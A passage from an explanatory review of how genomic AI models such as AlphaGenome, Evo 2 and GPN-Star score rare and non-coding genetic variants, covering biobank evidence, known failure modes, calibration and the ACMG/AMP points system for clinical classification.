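Chow and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Since then, though, laboratory measurements have brought more striking progress on uncertain variants. *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification* (2026) merged results from several large experiments and sorted *BRCA2* missense variants by how likely they were to be pathogenic. In All of Us, the odds of carrying a variant from the group most likely to be pathogenic were 5.46 times as high among breast cancer patients as among women without cancer (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). For missense variants that clinical rules already classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the odds were 7.66 times as high.

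All the patients in this comparison had received clinical genetic testing, so they probably had more family history of cancer than most patients, which would raise both figures. The result still links an experiment in cells to illness in people, which a good correlation between a model and an assay does not do.

### Groups of non-coding variants

Exomes leave out most of the variants that are hardest to interpret. In *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026) searched whole genomes for rare variants that affect height, body mass index (BMI) or waist-to-hip ratio. They looked for associations in 447,461 UK Biobank participants and tried to replicate them in 225,515 people from All of Us.

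Non-coding variants are harder to group than coding ones. A gene has clear boundaries, and variants that disable it usually have similar effects. An upstream region may contain hundreds of rare variants, most of which do nothing, while the others may raise or lower the gene's activity. Hawkes and colleagues therefore used two other tests alongside the burden test. SKAT allows for variants with opposite effects, and ACAT also allows for some variants with no effect. They ran the tests on untranslated and other regions and on overlapping windows of 2,000 letters, in some cases keeping only variants with high scores from older tools such as CADD.

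The researchers found 51 groups of non-coding variants associated with height or BMI after accounting for known variants from earlier studies. Six of the groups were in 5′ untranslated regions and four were upstream of genes. The researchers could test 50 of the 51 in the All of Us cohort. Only six passed the usual threshold of a 5% chance of a false positive, where two or three would be expected by chance, and three passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Of 118 groups of coding variants, 91 passed the usual threshold and 45 passed the stricter one.

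Some of the 44 non-coding groups that failed to replicate may be false positives. Others may be real but have too few carriers in All of Us, which is smaller and more diverse than the British biobank and so would lack many of its variants. An association between a group of rare non-coding variants and a trait is still fairly weak evidence if it has been found in only one biobank.

Gareth Hawkes, the study's first author, later used AlphaGenome Atlas to choose the variants for such groups. He tested the groups for associations with the levels of 2,028 proteins in the blood of up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. According to Switzerland Omics, Hawkes kept only the rare non-coding variants whose predictions ranked in the top 1%, then applied the same kinds of statistical test as before. With this filter, he found 22% more independent associations between groups of non-coding variants and protein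 levels. After he further adjusted for single variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 groups remained, 177 of them from the Atlas filters.

The region upstream of *PLA2G7*, a gene that Google DeepMind describes as linked to ageing, shows how the filter works.

| Variants kept | Number of variants | Best p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All rare variants | 526 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Those chosen with JARVIS, an older score | 33 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
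| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The first result missed the study's threshold for significance. In a simple burden test of the four AVI variants, carriers had on average 1.73 standard deviations less of the protein. Four variants chosen at random would almost never have such a large combined effect, so this is good evidence that AVI can find functional variants in a region with few clinical labels. JARVIS also did well, which suggests that AVI's advantage over older tools is smaller than its advantage over using no filter.

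Hawkes also used the top 1% of predictions to find 19 regions of the genome associated with BMI. These regions need testing in a second biobank, because few of the earlier non-coding groups replicated in All of Us. A low blood level of one protein also doesn't mean that a person has a disease.

### Common variants in enhancers

Common variants have thousands of carriers, so each one can be studied individually. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of common variants for association with a trait. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so a variant with no effect can appear to influence a trait because it usually accompanies one that does. Fine-mapping is a statistical method for estimating which of the neighbouring variants is responsible.

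Ye and colleagues tested models on non-coding variants from fine-mapping studies of 83 UK Biobank traits. The test was whether models could separate variants with a more than 90% probability of being causal from those with a probability below 1%. GPN-Star's mammal version did best, AlphaGenome and two older sequence-to-function models had moderate success, and Evo 2 had little. A laboratory ranking common non-coding variants therefore has good reason to prefer GPN-Star to Evo 2.

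GPN-Star also beat AlphaMissense on fine-mapped missense variants from 65 traits, whereas GPN-MSA did much worse than AlphaMissense in Curtis's tests. GPN-Star is a better model than GPN-MSA, but the choice of test variants may explain as much of the difference in results. AlphaMissense's developers trained it to treat common variants as harmless, which helps it with rare variants but may hinder it when the causal variants are common.

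Another analysis by GPN-Star's developers, Ye and colleagues, bears more directly on enhancers. They took the 0.1% of common variants that each model scored as most constrained and estimated how much of the inherited variation in 106 traits those variants explained, relative to their number. The variants selected by GPN-Star's primate version explained the most for their number, and the improvement over earlier scores was particularly large in enhancers. About a quarter of these variants lay in distant enhancers, 2.4 times the proportion among other common variants. This is some of the best evidence that a DNA language model can detect enhancer variants that matter in people.

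But common variants usually have tiny effects. Near *FGF18*, a gene that affects growth, Hawkes and colleagues list seven common variants from earlier research, with effects on height ranging from a loss of 0.26 cm to a gain of 0.13 cm. Doctors looking for the cause of a child's severe disorder need a model that recognises rare variants with large effects, and success with common variants is only indirect evidence that a model can do this.

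### From a group to one person

The burden test gives an average effect for the four *PLA2G7* variants, and different individual effects could produce the same average. Each variant might lower the protein by about 1.7 standard deviations. Or, if the variants had equal numbers of carriers, three might lower it by 2.3 and the fourth might have no effect. In that case, AVI's prediction would mislead carriers of the fourth variant, because it ranked all four in its top 1%.

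For example, rare variants in the 5′ untranslated region of *FGF18* were associated, as a group, with height in UK Biobank and again in All of Us. Eight of them had at least five copies in UK Biobank, and their estimated effects ranged from a gain of 6.71 cm to a loss of 2.94 cm. A carrier couldn't tell from the group association whether to expect to be taller or shorter than average. A likelihood score can't help either, because it doesn't indicate whether a variant increases or decreases height.

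Switzerland Omics points out that an association shows a filter is useful for finding genes, but doesn't confirm that a particular variant alters the predicted gene, in the predicted cell type, by the predicted amount. AVI also combines AlphaGenome's predictions with conservation and other information, so its success can't be credited to any one of them.

An AVI score of 20 means only that a variant ranks in the top 1% of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes, along with about 90 million others, not that it has a 99% chance of causing disease. Some descriptions of the Atlas don't make this clear. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* says that the higher a variant's number, the more likely it is to cause disease, which may be true on average. Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, was more careful, describing the Atlas to Scientific American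 as a starting point that may be especially useful for research involving more than one variant.

Researchers can sometimes confirm the effect of a single rare non-coding variant in a biobank. Hawkes and colleagues found that a one-letter insertion in *MIR497*, a gene for a small regulatory RNA, changes height by about 3.8 cm, and the result held up in All of Us. The insertion is on 0.014% of chromosomes, or about 125 copies among the UK Biobank participants. They also tried to repeat the results for seven variants that had ten or fewer copies in UK Biobank, but none passed even the usual significance threshold.

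With so few carriers, a doctor could be misled about whether a variant is harmful. Suppose a variant has five carriers and raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 40%. On average, two of the five would be ill, but there would be an 8% chance that all five were well. If the variant were harmless and left the risk at 10%, there would still be an 8% chance that two or more were ill.

Larger biobanks will help with variants that are rare but not unique. Lu, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic common and rare variant association testing in 392,030 whole genomes*, combined All of Us with UK Biobank, covering up to 786,871 people. They found 193 associations that neither biobank had shown on its own, each between a trait and variants likely to disable a gene. But even in this combined sample, a variant carried by one person in 100,000 would have about eight carriers, and a child's de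 novo variant would typically have none.

The evidence for such a child has to come from the family and the laboratory. Researchers at the Broad Institute used AVI to search the genomes of people with undiagnosed rare diseases and found a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would lengthen the protein. An experiment on 796 variants in that part of the gene supported the prediction. AVI helped the researchers find the variant, but the case for it rests on the experiment and the gene's known link to epilepsy, and a biobank association could not have replaced that evidence.

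### Who is in a biobank

Biobank participants are not a random sample of the population. They are volunteers, who tend to be healthier than other people their age. The UK Biobank participants in *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* (2025) were 56.5 years old on average when they joined. Few people with a severe developmental disorder would reach that age and then volunteer for a study, so UK Biobank data are of little use for studying the diseases for which doctors most often sequence a child's whole genome.

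Estimates of penetrance, the share of carriers who develop a disease, depend on who is studied. If a variant makes many carriers too ill to volunteer, those who do join are the milder cases, and the variant looks less dangerous than it is. Studies of families in specialist clinics have the opposite bias, because doctors refer families in which several people are ill. The true penetrance is often somewhere between the two estimates.

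The effects of even a well-established pathogenic variant differ widely between carriers. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* examined the reasons in people with variants that cause inherited forms of high cholesterol, obesity and diabetes. Two people with the same *LDLR* variant may have different cholesterol levels because of their other genes, diet or medication. A model that scores only the variant can't predict that difference. Because some carriers never develop the disease (incomplete penetrance), a healthy carrier doesn't prove that a high score was wrong.

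Most of the evidence also comes from people of European ancestry, who made up 93.7% of the volunteers in that study. Hawkes and colleagues limited their main search to UK Biobank's European participants because the next largest groups, with 9,901 people of South Asian ancestry and 7,788 of African ancestry, were too small, but they added both groups in a secondary analysis. All of Us is more diverse, with 54,940 people of African ancestry in the same study. For single variants with enough carriers to test in All of Us, 137 of the 138 comparisons that passed the usual threshold in one ancestry group or another showed an effect in the same direction as in UK Biobank.

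But that comparison includes only variants found in Europeans. If a variant were carried by 1 in 5,000 people of South Asian ancestry and by nobody else, UK Biobank would have about two carriers. We could learn almost nothing from their health about whether a high score was right.

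## Where do the predictions fail, and why?

Nobody can directly check the score of a variant that has no clinical label and hardly any carriers, but researchers can build tests in which the right answer follows from basic biology. For example, a change that stops a gene from working should score as damaging, and irrelevant details of the surrounding DNA shouldn't affect a variant's score. Such tests have exposed several ways the models go wrong. When this happens, the software usually still returns an ordinary-looking number, so a user would discover the problem only by running an extra check.

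### Evo 2's blind spots

Mathur and Sachidanandam, in *Benchmarking DNA Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 on well-understood features of nuclear and mitochondrial DNA and on curated sets of variants, and found systematic blind spots in short-range signals such as codon usage bias. Most amino acids have several codons, the three-letter units in which cells read coding DNA (GAA and GAG both stand for glutamic acid). Each species uses some codons more often than their synonyms, and this bias can affect how efficiently a cell makes a protein. Evo 2 was also sensitive to features of the surrounding DNA that should make no biological difference. Mathur and Sachidanandam argue that these results challenge claims that the model can predict pathogenicity zero-shot.

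The codon result is compatible with the developers' finding that Evo 2 penalises changes to a codon's third letter less than changes to the first two. A model can learn that third letters are flexible without learning which synonymous codons are most common in human genes. The result may arise partly because Evo 2 learned from the DNA of bacteria, plants and animals, which favour different codons, so it has to infer from the surrounding sequence which preferences apply.

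The sensitivity to context may come partly from how users calculate Evo 2's score, which they do by adding up log probabilities across a window that includes about 4,000 letters after the variant. If the log probability of each of those letters fell by just 0.001, the total would fall by 4, more than the 2.7 that the changed letter itself contributed in the earlier example.

A user would see neither problem in a single run, but can score the same variant again with a shorter window, or with the window shifted by a few hundred letters. If the variant's rank among the patient's other candidates changes a lot, its score depends too much on the choice of window. For synonymous variants, a more specialised model may help more. In Arc Institute's *The Hidden “Grammar” Revealed by CodonFM, our Foundation Models for Codons*, Laksshman Sundaram explains that these variants are hard to predict because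 they leave the protein unchanged and their effects on translation are often subtle. By its developers' own assessment, CodonFM, which learns from codon usage, performed well on these variants without extra training.

Evo 2 can also do poorly on ordinary missense variants in a particular gene. *Beyond the Black Box* examines *ACVRL1*, a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. On 39 variants that several tools could score, Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.847 for CADD and 0.935 for AlphaMissense. Only 11 of the 39 were in the benign group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On a larger set of 309 variants, 13 of them benign, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.797, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.656 to 0.921. A laboratory that knew only Evo 2's strong results on *BRCA1* could overestimate its accuracy on *ACVRL1*.

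### Working DNA that evolution never made

Users of likelihood scores assume that an improbable sequence is damaged. In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) tested genomic language models on sequences that work but look nothing like natural DNA.

Nullsettes are broken versions of artificial genes that other researchers had shown to be highly active in bacteria, yeast or human cells. Many of the original genes combined parts from unrelated species, such as a jellyfish protein with a bacterial promoter, and some had promoters made of random DNA letters. In each Nullsette, one essential part has been moved to a place where it cannot do its job. One type puts the terminator, which ends transcription, before the protein-coding sequence. There are 11 types for yeast and human genes and 19 for bacterial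 ones. The Nullsettes exist only on a computer, but the rules of gene expression imply that none of them could produce the protein.

A model passed on a type of change if it gave the broken versions a significantly lower average likelihood than the working ones. This standard is easy to meet because each of the five datasets had 1,500 working genes, so an average drop of about a twentieth of a standard deviation would be enough. Even so, nine of the twelve models passed on fewer than half of the types in at least one dataset. Only Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version and a much smaller model, GENERanno, did consistently well. GENERanno's training concentrated on active regions of genomes, which may explain how it matched Evo 2 with a fourteenth of the parameters.

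The models tended to do worse on changes that disrupted more steps of gene expression, although those should be the easiest to recognise. They also did worse when the working gene had a random promoter instead of a natural one. Accuracy fell sharply as the likelihood of the working sequence fell. On bacterial genes with random promoters, one version of Nucleotide Transformer failed almost completely when the working sequence's log-likelihood was below −27, but succeeded more than 80% of the time when it was above −22.

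Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from evolution and don't capture how genes work. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, though the score stops being informative either way. If a model already gives a sequence about the same likelihood as random letters, breaking the sequence can't lower that likelihood much further.

A patient's single-letter variant lies in ordinary human DNA, so these results don't imply that most models would fail on it. They matter more for large rearrangements that move a promoter or join parts of two genes, because the resulting sequence may have no natural counterpart.

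### One threshold for the whole genome

AlphaGenome's developers don't recommend a cut-off score above which a variant deserves attention, though users often want one. A single cut-off makes sense only if a score means the same thing everywhere in the genome, and a member of the team wrote on the model's community forum in 2025 that calibration might differ between classes of variant and types of prediction.

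*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint, tests this with 20,549 single-letter variants in 15 regulatory elements (promoters and enhancers). Reporter assays had already measured each variant's effect. For each element, the preprint divides the spread of AlphaGenome's predictions by the spread of the measurements, so a ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal. These are eight of the 15 elements.

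| Gene controlled | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Correlation between predictions and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *FOXE1* | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

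AlphaGenome's predictions typically varied more than twice as much as the measurements near genes, but a tenth as much at enhancers 10,000 letters or more away. A raw score of 0.1 is therefore about a seventh of the typical spread of predictions at the *HBB* promoter but about twelve times the typical spread at the *SORT1* enhancer.

When the author pooled all the variants and used the size of the raw score to pick out those with a measurable effect, the AUROC was about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Lu and colleagues found that pooling can make a model look more accurate than it is on clinical databases, but here it hid some of the model's information about individual elements.

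The preprint suggests local calibration as a remedy, which means comparing each score with others from the same part of the genome. This raised the pooled AUROC only to 0.59, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.08 to +0.14. Local calibration may still help, but mismatched scales seem to explain only a little of the poor result. Weak predictions within each element probably matter more. The median correlation across the 15 elements was 0.19, so the preprint's claim that AlphaGenome "ranks variants well within a locus" is too strong.

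The comparison also puts AlphaGenome at an avoidable disadvantage. The preprint used the largest value across about 400 of the model's RNA prediction tracks. AlphaGenome's developers got an average correlation of 0.57 on similar assays by using predicted DNA accessibility in the matching cell type. Reporter assays also remove most of the distance between an enhancer and its gene, while AlphaGenome predicts the effect at the natural distance. If real effects weaken with distance, even a perfect model would predict a narrower spread than the assay measured. The preprint acknowledges that the assay may not match the effect on the native gene, so it doesn't establish how much of the pattern is due to model error.

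C228T, one of the 777 variants in the *TERT* promoter, is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. It creates a binding site that activates the gene, and it had the largest effect of any variant in the assay. AlphaGenome correctly predicted an increase in activity but ranked the mutation fourteenth. This is a modest error, because fourteenth is still in the top 2%, but a researcher who tested only the top 10 predictions would miss the mutation.

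Converting raw scores from one track to genome-wide percentiles wouldn't solve the problem, because it leaves the variants in the same order. AlphaGenome Atlas, released in September 2026, makes such comparisons tempting because it gives each change a single score, AVI. Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* calls this "a simple score". The preprint didn't test AVI, so the AUROC of 0.56 doesn't apply to it. Scores for missense variants have a similar problem. The Brotman Baty Institute reports that the right calibration can differ from gene to gene.

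The preprint also describes an error that a user could easily miss. Older publications give C228T's position in the previous version of the human reference genome, which is 115 letters away from its position in the current version. When the author submitted the old position, AlphaGenome's interface accepted a reference letter that doesn't occur there and returned a score without an error message. Laboratories can prevent this by checking every reference letter against the genome before requesting a score.

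### Mutation rates that look like selection

GPN-Star's developers correct its scores for mutation rates because a change can be rare without being harmful. Suppose two changes are equally harmless, but one arises ten times as often and so appears in ten times as many of the genomes a model learns from. Without a correction, a model that learned only these frequencies would score the rarer change lower by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), and a user would wrongly conclude that it was more harmful.

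*Mutation rate heterogeneity biases variant effect prediction and reveals genuine mutational robustness* (2026) tested 50 prediction tools for bias caused by differences in mutation rate, using 13.5 million mutations in 6,659 human genes. The study comes from Donate Weghorn's group at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Prediction Tools May Misjudge Mutation Risks, Study Finds*, almost all the tools overestimated the harm of mutations that arise less often than average and underestimated the harm of those that arise more often. The affected tools include AlphaMissense and popEVE.

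Another possible explanation was that frequent mutations really are less harmful, because evolution has made proteins robust to them. Weghorn's group checked this with another laboratory's measurements of hundreds of thousands of mutations in 500 protein fragments. Frequent mutations did tend to be slightly less damaging, but the difference was too small to explain the tools' bias.

The bias affects some kinds of gene more than others. The tools probably exaggerate the harm of mutations in genes for DNA repair, sperm function and cilia, the tiny hairs on many cells. They probably understate it in genes linked to intellectual disability and to conditions that a child can inherit from one parent. Many of the children whose genomes doctors sequence have these conditions.

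Developers of some of the tools expect the bias to have a modest effect on diagnosis, because clearly damaging variants would still look damaging and the bias would mostly reorder variants with moderate scores. Weghorn agrees that most variants would shift only gradually, though some could flip from harmless to harmful. The study doesn't show how often the bias changes a patient's result. But variants of uncertain significance are more likely than most to have moderate scores, so the developers' reply is less reassuring for patients who have them.

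The researchers propose adding maps of mutation rates to the software. GPN-Star's correction accounts for the kind of mutation, but mutation rates also depend on location. *Non-adaptive evolutionary forces predominantly shape nucleotide composition near human transcription start sites* (Palazzo, 2026) describes a sharp peak of inherited mutations where transcription of protein-coding genes begins. The peak also appears in de novo mutations from families, so these mutations still arise today. A correction based only on which letters change would miss the peak, and a model that doesn't correct for location might underestimate the harm of promoter variants.

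Palazzo also finds that local mutation biases and gene conversion, a DNA repair process that can favour G and C over A and T, explain the mix of letters near these start sites better than selection does. A DNA language model trained to predict letters learns the patterns left by these processes along with those due to selection, and its likelihood score doesn't separate them.

A user can't detect the bias from one variant's score, but a laboratory could look up how often that kind of mutation arises at that location and treat a moderate score more cautiously if the rate is unusual.

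### The same variant in another person's genome

Nearly all published scores are computed with the variant placed in the reference genome, but a patient's DNA differs from that genome at millions of other positions. In *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects*, Schilder, Liu and colleagues examined how much these differences affect the scores. They took sequences from 3,819 people around the world, added about 85,000 known variants to them one at a time, and scored each variant in each background. They used protein language models for missense variants, SpliceAI for splicing, and Flashzoi, a sequence-to-function model, for untranslated regions. They didn't test Evo 2 or AlphaGenome.

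A variant's score often depended on which version of the protein carried it. Among missense variants with at least 20 available versions of the protein, more than 95% had scores that clustered around two or more values. ClinVar lists one variant in *VHL*, a gene linked to inherited cancers, as pathogenic. It scored as benign in the reference sequence but as highly damaging in a version of the protein found in people of African ancestry.

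A *BRCA1* variant illustrates one plausible mechanism. In most backgrounds, the variant creates a false splice site, and SpliceAI scores it as high as 0.996 out of 1. Two sequences found only in South Asian participants have a different letter right next to the variant. That letter removes the AG pair the false site needs, and in one of the two sequences the score falls to 0.02. A laboratory that reads both letters together could score them as a single change and avoid the false alarm.

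In untranslated regions, the predicted effects of pathogenic variants in *CTNS* and *MLH1* varied more than tenfold between genetic backgrounds, and using the reference sequence underestimated both effects. Two variants labelled benign, in *FGD4* and *ARSA*, looked pathogenic in many backgrounds.

Some of this variation may be real biology and some may be model error. Schilder and colleagues say they can't separate the two, because nobody has measured the same variants across many human backgrounds. For splicing, they did compare SpliceAI with an experiment on about 30,000 *BRCA2* sequences, some with two changes, and the model captured some of the interactions between changes. There is less reason to trust the predicted differences in regulatory DNA. Earlier work found that Enformer, an older sequence-to-function model, can do poorly at predicting gene activity from people's own genomes.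 A person's DNA also differs from the reference at about 540 positions in the half-million-letter window that Schilder and colleagues gave Flashzoi, so many small errors could add up.

Averaging each variant's score across all the backgrounds improved its agreement with most of 95 annotations. Many of those annotations come from other prediction tools or from conservation, so this is only modest support for averaging. A clinician with the patient's full sequence could instead score the variant in both that sequence and the reference. A large difference between the two scores would be a good reason not to rely on either. This check isn't possible with published tables such as those for GPN-Star and AVI, which contain only one score per variant.

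Differences between individuals' genetic backgrounds don't necessarily make a tool less accurate for a whole ancestry group. Hoffing and colleagues compared established missense predictors across major ancestry groups. A predictor's accuracy depended on how rare the variants were, and the groups differed in how many rare variants people carried. For variants of similar frequency, the predictors performed about equally well in each group. This supports using them widely for missense variants, but we can't conclude from it whether DNA models perform equally well on enhancer variants, for which alignments or laboratory measurements may be less complete.

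A predictor that is equally accurate for everyone would still give more uncertain findings to people from poorly sampled populations, because they tend to have more variants that look rare. If it wrongly flags 2% of rare harmless variants, a person with 100 such variants would have two false alarms on average, and a person with 200 would have four.

Rastogi, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that predictors that use population frequency do worse at distinguishing pathogenic variants from very rare benign ones.

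### Too much, the wrong kind, or too far away

Far more changes can break a protein (loss of function) than can make it overactive or give it a new activity (gain of function). A model of evolutionary constraint can detect that a position matters, but its score doesn't show what a change there would do. In *FGFR3*, for example, one amino acid change makes the protein overactive and causes achondroplasia, a form of short stature. A change that stops the cell from making the protein would probably get a more extreme score, but it wouldn't cause achondroplasia.

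In regulatory DNA, a variant can cause disease by creating a new site in a sequence that had no function. C228T creates a binding site, and other variants create false splice sites deep in introns. The original letters there may be under little constraint, so a model based on conservation may give the variant an unremarkable score. AlphaGenome has an advantage here because it predicts the direction of the effect, as it did for C228T.

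Other variants are dominant-negative, meaning the altered protein interferes with the normal one. Each molecule of type I collagen, which strengthens bone, combines two chains from the gene *COL1A1* with one from another gene. If one copy of *COL1A1* produces no chains, the person makes about half the usual amount of collagen, but all of it is normal. If that copy produces faulty chains instead, three-quarters of the molecules contain at least one faulty chain (1 − ½ × ½). Faulty chains therefore often cause more severe brittle bone disease than missing ones. A model that scored the variant that eliminates the chains as more damaging would get the order of severity wrong.

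A clinician can allow for these problems when the mechanism of disease in the gene is known. If only gain-of-function variants cause the patient's condition, a score that mainly indicates loss of protein function is poor evidence for the diagnosis. Clinicians can't make this adjustment when the mechanism is unknown, because the score doesn't identify it.

The effects of distant enhancer variants on RNA are hard to predict because a model must recognise the enhancer, link it to the right gene, and estimate how much the gene depends on it. In the AlphaGenome preprint, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at most 0.26 for each of the seven elements more than 9,000 letters from their genes. AlphaGenome's RNA predictions for control variants also shrank about 25-fold between promoters and positions 100,000 letters away, while its accessibility predictions shrank only about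 twofold. A predicted RNA change near zero is therefore weak evidence that a distant variant is harmless. The accessibility prediction for the relevant tissue is also worth checking, although a change in accessibility doesn't show which gene is affected or whether the person will be ill.

### Can a score come with a warning?

Evo 2, GPN-Star and AlphaGenome all return scores without a margin of error. A likelihood score's distance from zero doesn't measure how sure the model is, so even a very negative score isn't a confident diagnosis. Users have to look elsewhere for signs that a prediction is unreliable.

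The Nullsettes test suggests that one such sign is the likelihood a model assigns to the original sequence, without the variant. For Evo 2 and two other models that did well, Jiang and colleagues estimated how high this likelihood had to be for the model to detect 85% of the broken genes. The threshold varied roughly linearly with sequence length. A laboratory could calculate the same likelihood for the DNA around a patient's variant, without extra work, and distrust scores from regions where it is unusually low.

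The thresholds come from artificial genes and may not carry over to human enhancers. A low likelihood is a reason to doubt the score, but a high one is only weak reassurance, because the model could assign a high probability to a stretch of DNA without having learned what it does. Repetitive DNA is easy to predict because the same pattern recurs, and the human reference genome was part of Evo 2's training data.

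Disagreement between related scores is another sign that a prediction may be unreliable. A user can compare GPN-Star's three versions, or score a variant in several genetic backgrounds, as Schilder and colleagues did. Developers can also train several copies of a model from different starting points and report how much their predictions vary. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Almost all of the 50 tools in the Barcelona study erred in the same direction, so their biases didn't cancel out.

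Software can also abstain, or give no answer, when the evidence is too weak. Conformal prediction, a standard method, uses labelled variants to set the score cutoffs. Suppose only 5% of known pathogenic variants score below 2 and only 5% of known benign ones score above 8. The software could call variants below 2 benign and those above 8 pathogenic, and give no answer for the rest. On new variants of the same kind, it would wrongly call about 5% of the pathogenic ones benign and about 5% of the benign ones pathogenic.

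The 5% error rates hold only for variants of the same kind as those used to set the limits. If a laboratory sets the limits with missense variants and applies them to enhancer variants, the enhancer variants could all score below 2, whether harmful or not, and the software would label every one benign with high confidence. Other uncertainty estimates also need to be checked against variants with known effects, to confirm that the predictions marked as confident are right more often than the rest.

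When a class of variants has no labelled data, a laboratory can decline to use predictions for the whole class instead of relying on a warning for each variant. Tenywa and colleagues did this when they declined to offer a CADD threshold for upstream, downstream and intergenic variants. A laboratory that does the same will miss some disease-causing variants, but it won't present an untested score as evidence.

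## How much weight may a score carry in a clinical classification?

Laboratories in many countries classify variants with the ACMG/AMP system, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) released in 2015 together with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The system limits how much each kind of evidence can count. A high score for a missense variant can now count as strong evidence, because researchers have checked such scores against thousands of labelled variants. They cannot yet check scores for enhancer variants this way, so a laboratory that gave those scores as much weight would be guessing.

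### Evidence points

The ACMG/AMP system for classifying variants has 28 criteria, each covering one kind of evidence (Laner, 2026, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*). For example, a variant might be de novo in a child whose symptoms fit the gene, or a computational tool might predict that it is harmful. Supporting evidence of harm is worth one point, Moderate two, Strong four and Very Strong eight. Evidence that a variant is harmless is worth negative points. The laboratory adds up the points and calls the variant uncertain if the total is 0 to 5, likely pathogenic if 6 to 9, and pathogenic if 10 or more.

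Each total corresponds to a factor that multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic:

odds of pathogenicity = 350^(points/8)

Eight points multiply the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 350, four points by 18.7 (the square root of 350), and one point by 2.08. To get a probability, the laboratory also needs a prior, which is the chance that the variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. The system assumes a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). One point raises those odds to 0.231, a probability of about 19%. Six points multiply the prior odds by 81, giving odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

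| Points | Name of a single piece of evidence, or class for a total | Odds multiplied by | Probability from a 10% prior | Probability from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supporting | 2.08 | 19% | 2% |
| 2 | Moderate | 4.33 | 32% | 4% |
| 4 | Strong | 18.7 | 68% | 16% |
| 6 | Lowest total for likely pathogenic | 81 | 90% | 45% |
| 8 | Very Strong | 350 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | Lowest total for pathogenic | 1,514 | 99.4% | 94% |

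Strong evidence on its own leaves a variant uncertain. For British laboratories, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) adds a further safeguard. It requires at least two criteria to move a variant out of the uncertain class, even if one of them is worth eight points, unless the variant is too common to cause the disease.

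### Which prior suits a non-coding variant?

With a prior of 1%, a variant with six points has only a 45% chance of being pathogenic, but the laboratory would still report it as likely pathogenic.

The 10% prior is probably too high even for many missense variants. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) estimated priors for missense variants in 648 genes and found that they ranged from almost 0 to 32%, with a median of 5%. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) gives average priors of about 4.5% for genes linked to disease and about 1% for all protein-coding genes. Most non-coding variants have no measurable effect, so their average prior must be lower still.

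A clinician can roughly estimate the prior for a particular child. Suppose the child has 80 de novo variants, nearly all of them non-coding, as the two *RNU4-2* patients did. The cause may be inherited, may be a large rearrangement, or may not be genetic at all, so suppose also that there is only a 5% chance that any of the non-coding variants is responsible. The average prior for each variant is then about 1 in 1,600, compared with 1 in 80 if exactly one of the 80 were known to be the cause. Starting from 1 in 1,600, six points would raise the probability to about 5%, and ten points, which meets the formal standard for "pathogenic", would raise it to about 49%.

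The 5% is only an illustration, and the prior rises as the clinician narrows the search. If one of the 80 variants lies in an enhancer known to control a gene whose loss causes exactly this child's symptoms, a prior of 10% may be reasonable. But the laboratory has then used the child's symptoms and the variant's de novo status to choose the prior, so it can't also award points for them. A laboratory that starts from 10% should be able to explain why this variant is so much more suspicious than the other 79.

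Durkie and colleagues note that laboratories often lack the information to set a prior, except when a doctor has requested a test of one gene or a few. They ask doctors to send a shortlist of plausible genes with a request for a whole genome. Doctors should send the shortlist before they see any scores, because a high score can make a gene seem relevant in hindsight, and the same score would then raise both the prior and the points.

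### How missense scores came to count for more

The 2015 ACMG/AMP rules capped computational predictions at Supporting, or one point. In 2022, Vikas Pejaver and colleagues showed that this cap was too cautious for some missense predictors. They worked with the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme that refines the rules. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to newer tools.

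For each possible score, the researchers calculate what proportion of labelled ClinVar variants with similar scores are pathogenic. They adjust this proportion to a prior of 4.41%, their estimate of the proportion of missense variants in disease genes that are pathogenic, because ClinVar contains a much higher share of pathogenic variants than a typical patient's DNA does. They repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies, and set each threshold at the cautious end of that range. They then check the thresholds on variants that ClinVar added later.

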